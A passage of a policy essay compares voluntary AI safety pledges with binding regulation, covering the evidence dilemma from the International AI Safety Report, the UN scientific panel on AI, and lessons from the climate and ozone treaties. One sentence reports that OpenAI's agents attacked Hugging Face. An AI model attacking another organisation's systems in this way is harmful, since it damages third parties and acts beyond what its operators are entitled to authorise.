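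Cato also worries that the government could punish companies without clear limits, for example through export controls, and mentions the restrictions the administration had already placed on Anthropic's models. Even if the rules stay voluntary, officials may still intervene under other powers, with less explanation than a statute would require, so a developer that feared this might prefer a law.

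Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. She gave no further argument there, but Sanger argues that drug companies can't approve their own medicines and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft, while OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it helps to create. Cato could answer that the agreement does bring in outsiders. But the Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, whereas the agreement gives an auditor no power to stop a release.

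Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the drafters had known voluntary promises would not be enough, which was why Biden followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, but he was criticising an agreement that Anthropic had signed. The dates support his account, since Biden signed the order in October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledge. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government.

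This is the clearest American case of a pledge leading to a binding rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which shows how easily a rule can be undone when Congress has not passed it. Three years after the first pledge, federal policy again relied on a pledge. The day after the new agreement was signed, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Duball calls the agreement a stopgap until Congress legislates, but Trump still opposes such legislation.

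### The evidence dilemma

Governments commissioned the first full *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit, and nearly a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it in January 2025. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI can change faster than researchers can study it, so policymakers often have to decide on limited evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to contain.

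Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 4 percent, yet that difference can determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would prevent an accident costing £500 million. If the chance of the accident this year is 1 percent, going without the safeguard costs £5 million on average, so waiting is cheaper. If the chance is 4 percent, the average cost rises to £20 million, and the safeguard is worth having.

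Waiting may also be worthwhile if research will settle the matter in time. A government could accept one year of risk to learn whether it needs the safeguard for the next twenty. But it gains nothing by waiting if the research is inconclusive, as Anthropic's long study of biological weapons was, or if an accident happens first.

The report identifies two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Some frameworks introduce safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If-then commitments can do either, depending on what they require when a test is inconclusive. The experts did not recommend particular policies. In January 2026 a British minister warned of both underreacting and overcorrecting, which is a fair description of the dilemma but no reason to rely on more study alone to resolve it.

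### What a scientific panel can oblige a state to do

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and produce an annual summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments and other interested groups discuss the findings and compare policies at the Dialogue. The Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

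No finding by the panel binds a state. Even if all forty experts agreed that a model was too dangerous to release, its developer's home government could still allow the release. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a United Nations panel reported that existing guardrails were "unraveling", according to Common Dreams. Such a warning may shame a government or strengthen its critics, but it can't replace a law.

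The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows that a body without such powers can still prepare the way for a treaty, even if some of its founders hoped for delay. Shardul Agrawala's *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998) traces the American preference for an intergovernmental panel to a dispute inside the Reagan administration. Some officials, notably at the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to move towards a climate convention. The Department of Energy was sceptical of an assessment that independent scientists produced at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria.

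An intergovernmental panel was a compromise acceptable both to departments that wanted to prepare for a treaty and to those that wanted to delay one. It would involve governments in assessing the science, which might eventually win their support for a treaty. The panel would also postpone negotiations and give officials more influence than they had over a small group of independent scientists.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first met in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. Governments began negotiating that winter and had a climate convention by 1992. If anyone supported the panel to prevent a treaty, they failed, though they had more success if their aim was to prevent binding limits. The panel was probably not the main reason for that success.

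### Why ozone limits came sooner than climate limits

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. They agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limit on any gas. They also adopted a resolution to keep working on a protocol and to meet in 1987, if possible, to adopt it. They met in Montreal that year and agreed to halve CFC production.

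The 1992 climate convention also began without binding limits. Developed countries only had to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. In Kyoto in 1997, they accepted binding targets that averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did not take effect until 2005. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and must report its progress, but is not legally required to meet the target. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over their thresholds.

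In 1995 climate negotiators gave themselves until 1997 to agree on stronger commitments, and they met that deadline too, so a missing deadline does not explain the difference. The ozone negotiators made better arrangements for later decisions. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases already covered, and the change binds every member without ratification by each parliament. By 1992 they had agreed to end most CFC production in developed countries by 1996.

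Under this system, governments had to review the scientific evidence on a fixed schedule. A finding became binding only if they voted for it, but no single country could veto the result. Neither the United Nations panel on AI nor the American pledges include a similar process.

The economics also favoured an ozone treaty. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could monitor production at a small number of factories. Substitutes were likely to be available soon, and DuPont came to support international limits that would create a market for them. Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, powered almost every economy, and replacing them meant rebuilding power stations, vehicles and heating systems. Many fossil fuel companies lobbied against limits, and few of them had a replacement they expected to profit from.

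Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, at least for now. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. The Commons committee warns, however, that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and nobody can reliably withdraw a model that others have copied. Developers also have no obvious substitute that would earn them as much as a more capable model. Some have asked for intervention while continuing to race one another.

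The most important difference from the Montreal Protocol may be the position of the United States. It had restricted CFCs in aerosols years before Montreal, and it pressed other countries to accept limits that would bind their producers too. It is now home to most of the leading AI developers, and in September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Sanger, Trump's talks with Xi Jinping that month produced one concrete agreement on AI, to bring experts from both countries together to begin discussing safety. Burnham's compact has a date of November 2027, but he has not secured American support for it or said that it would be binding.
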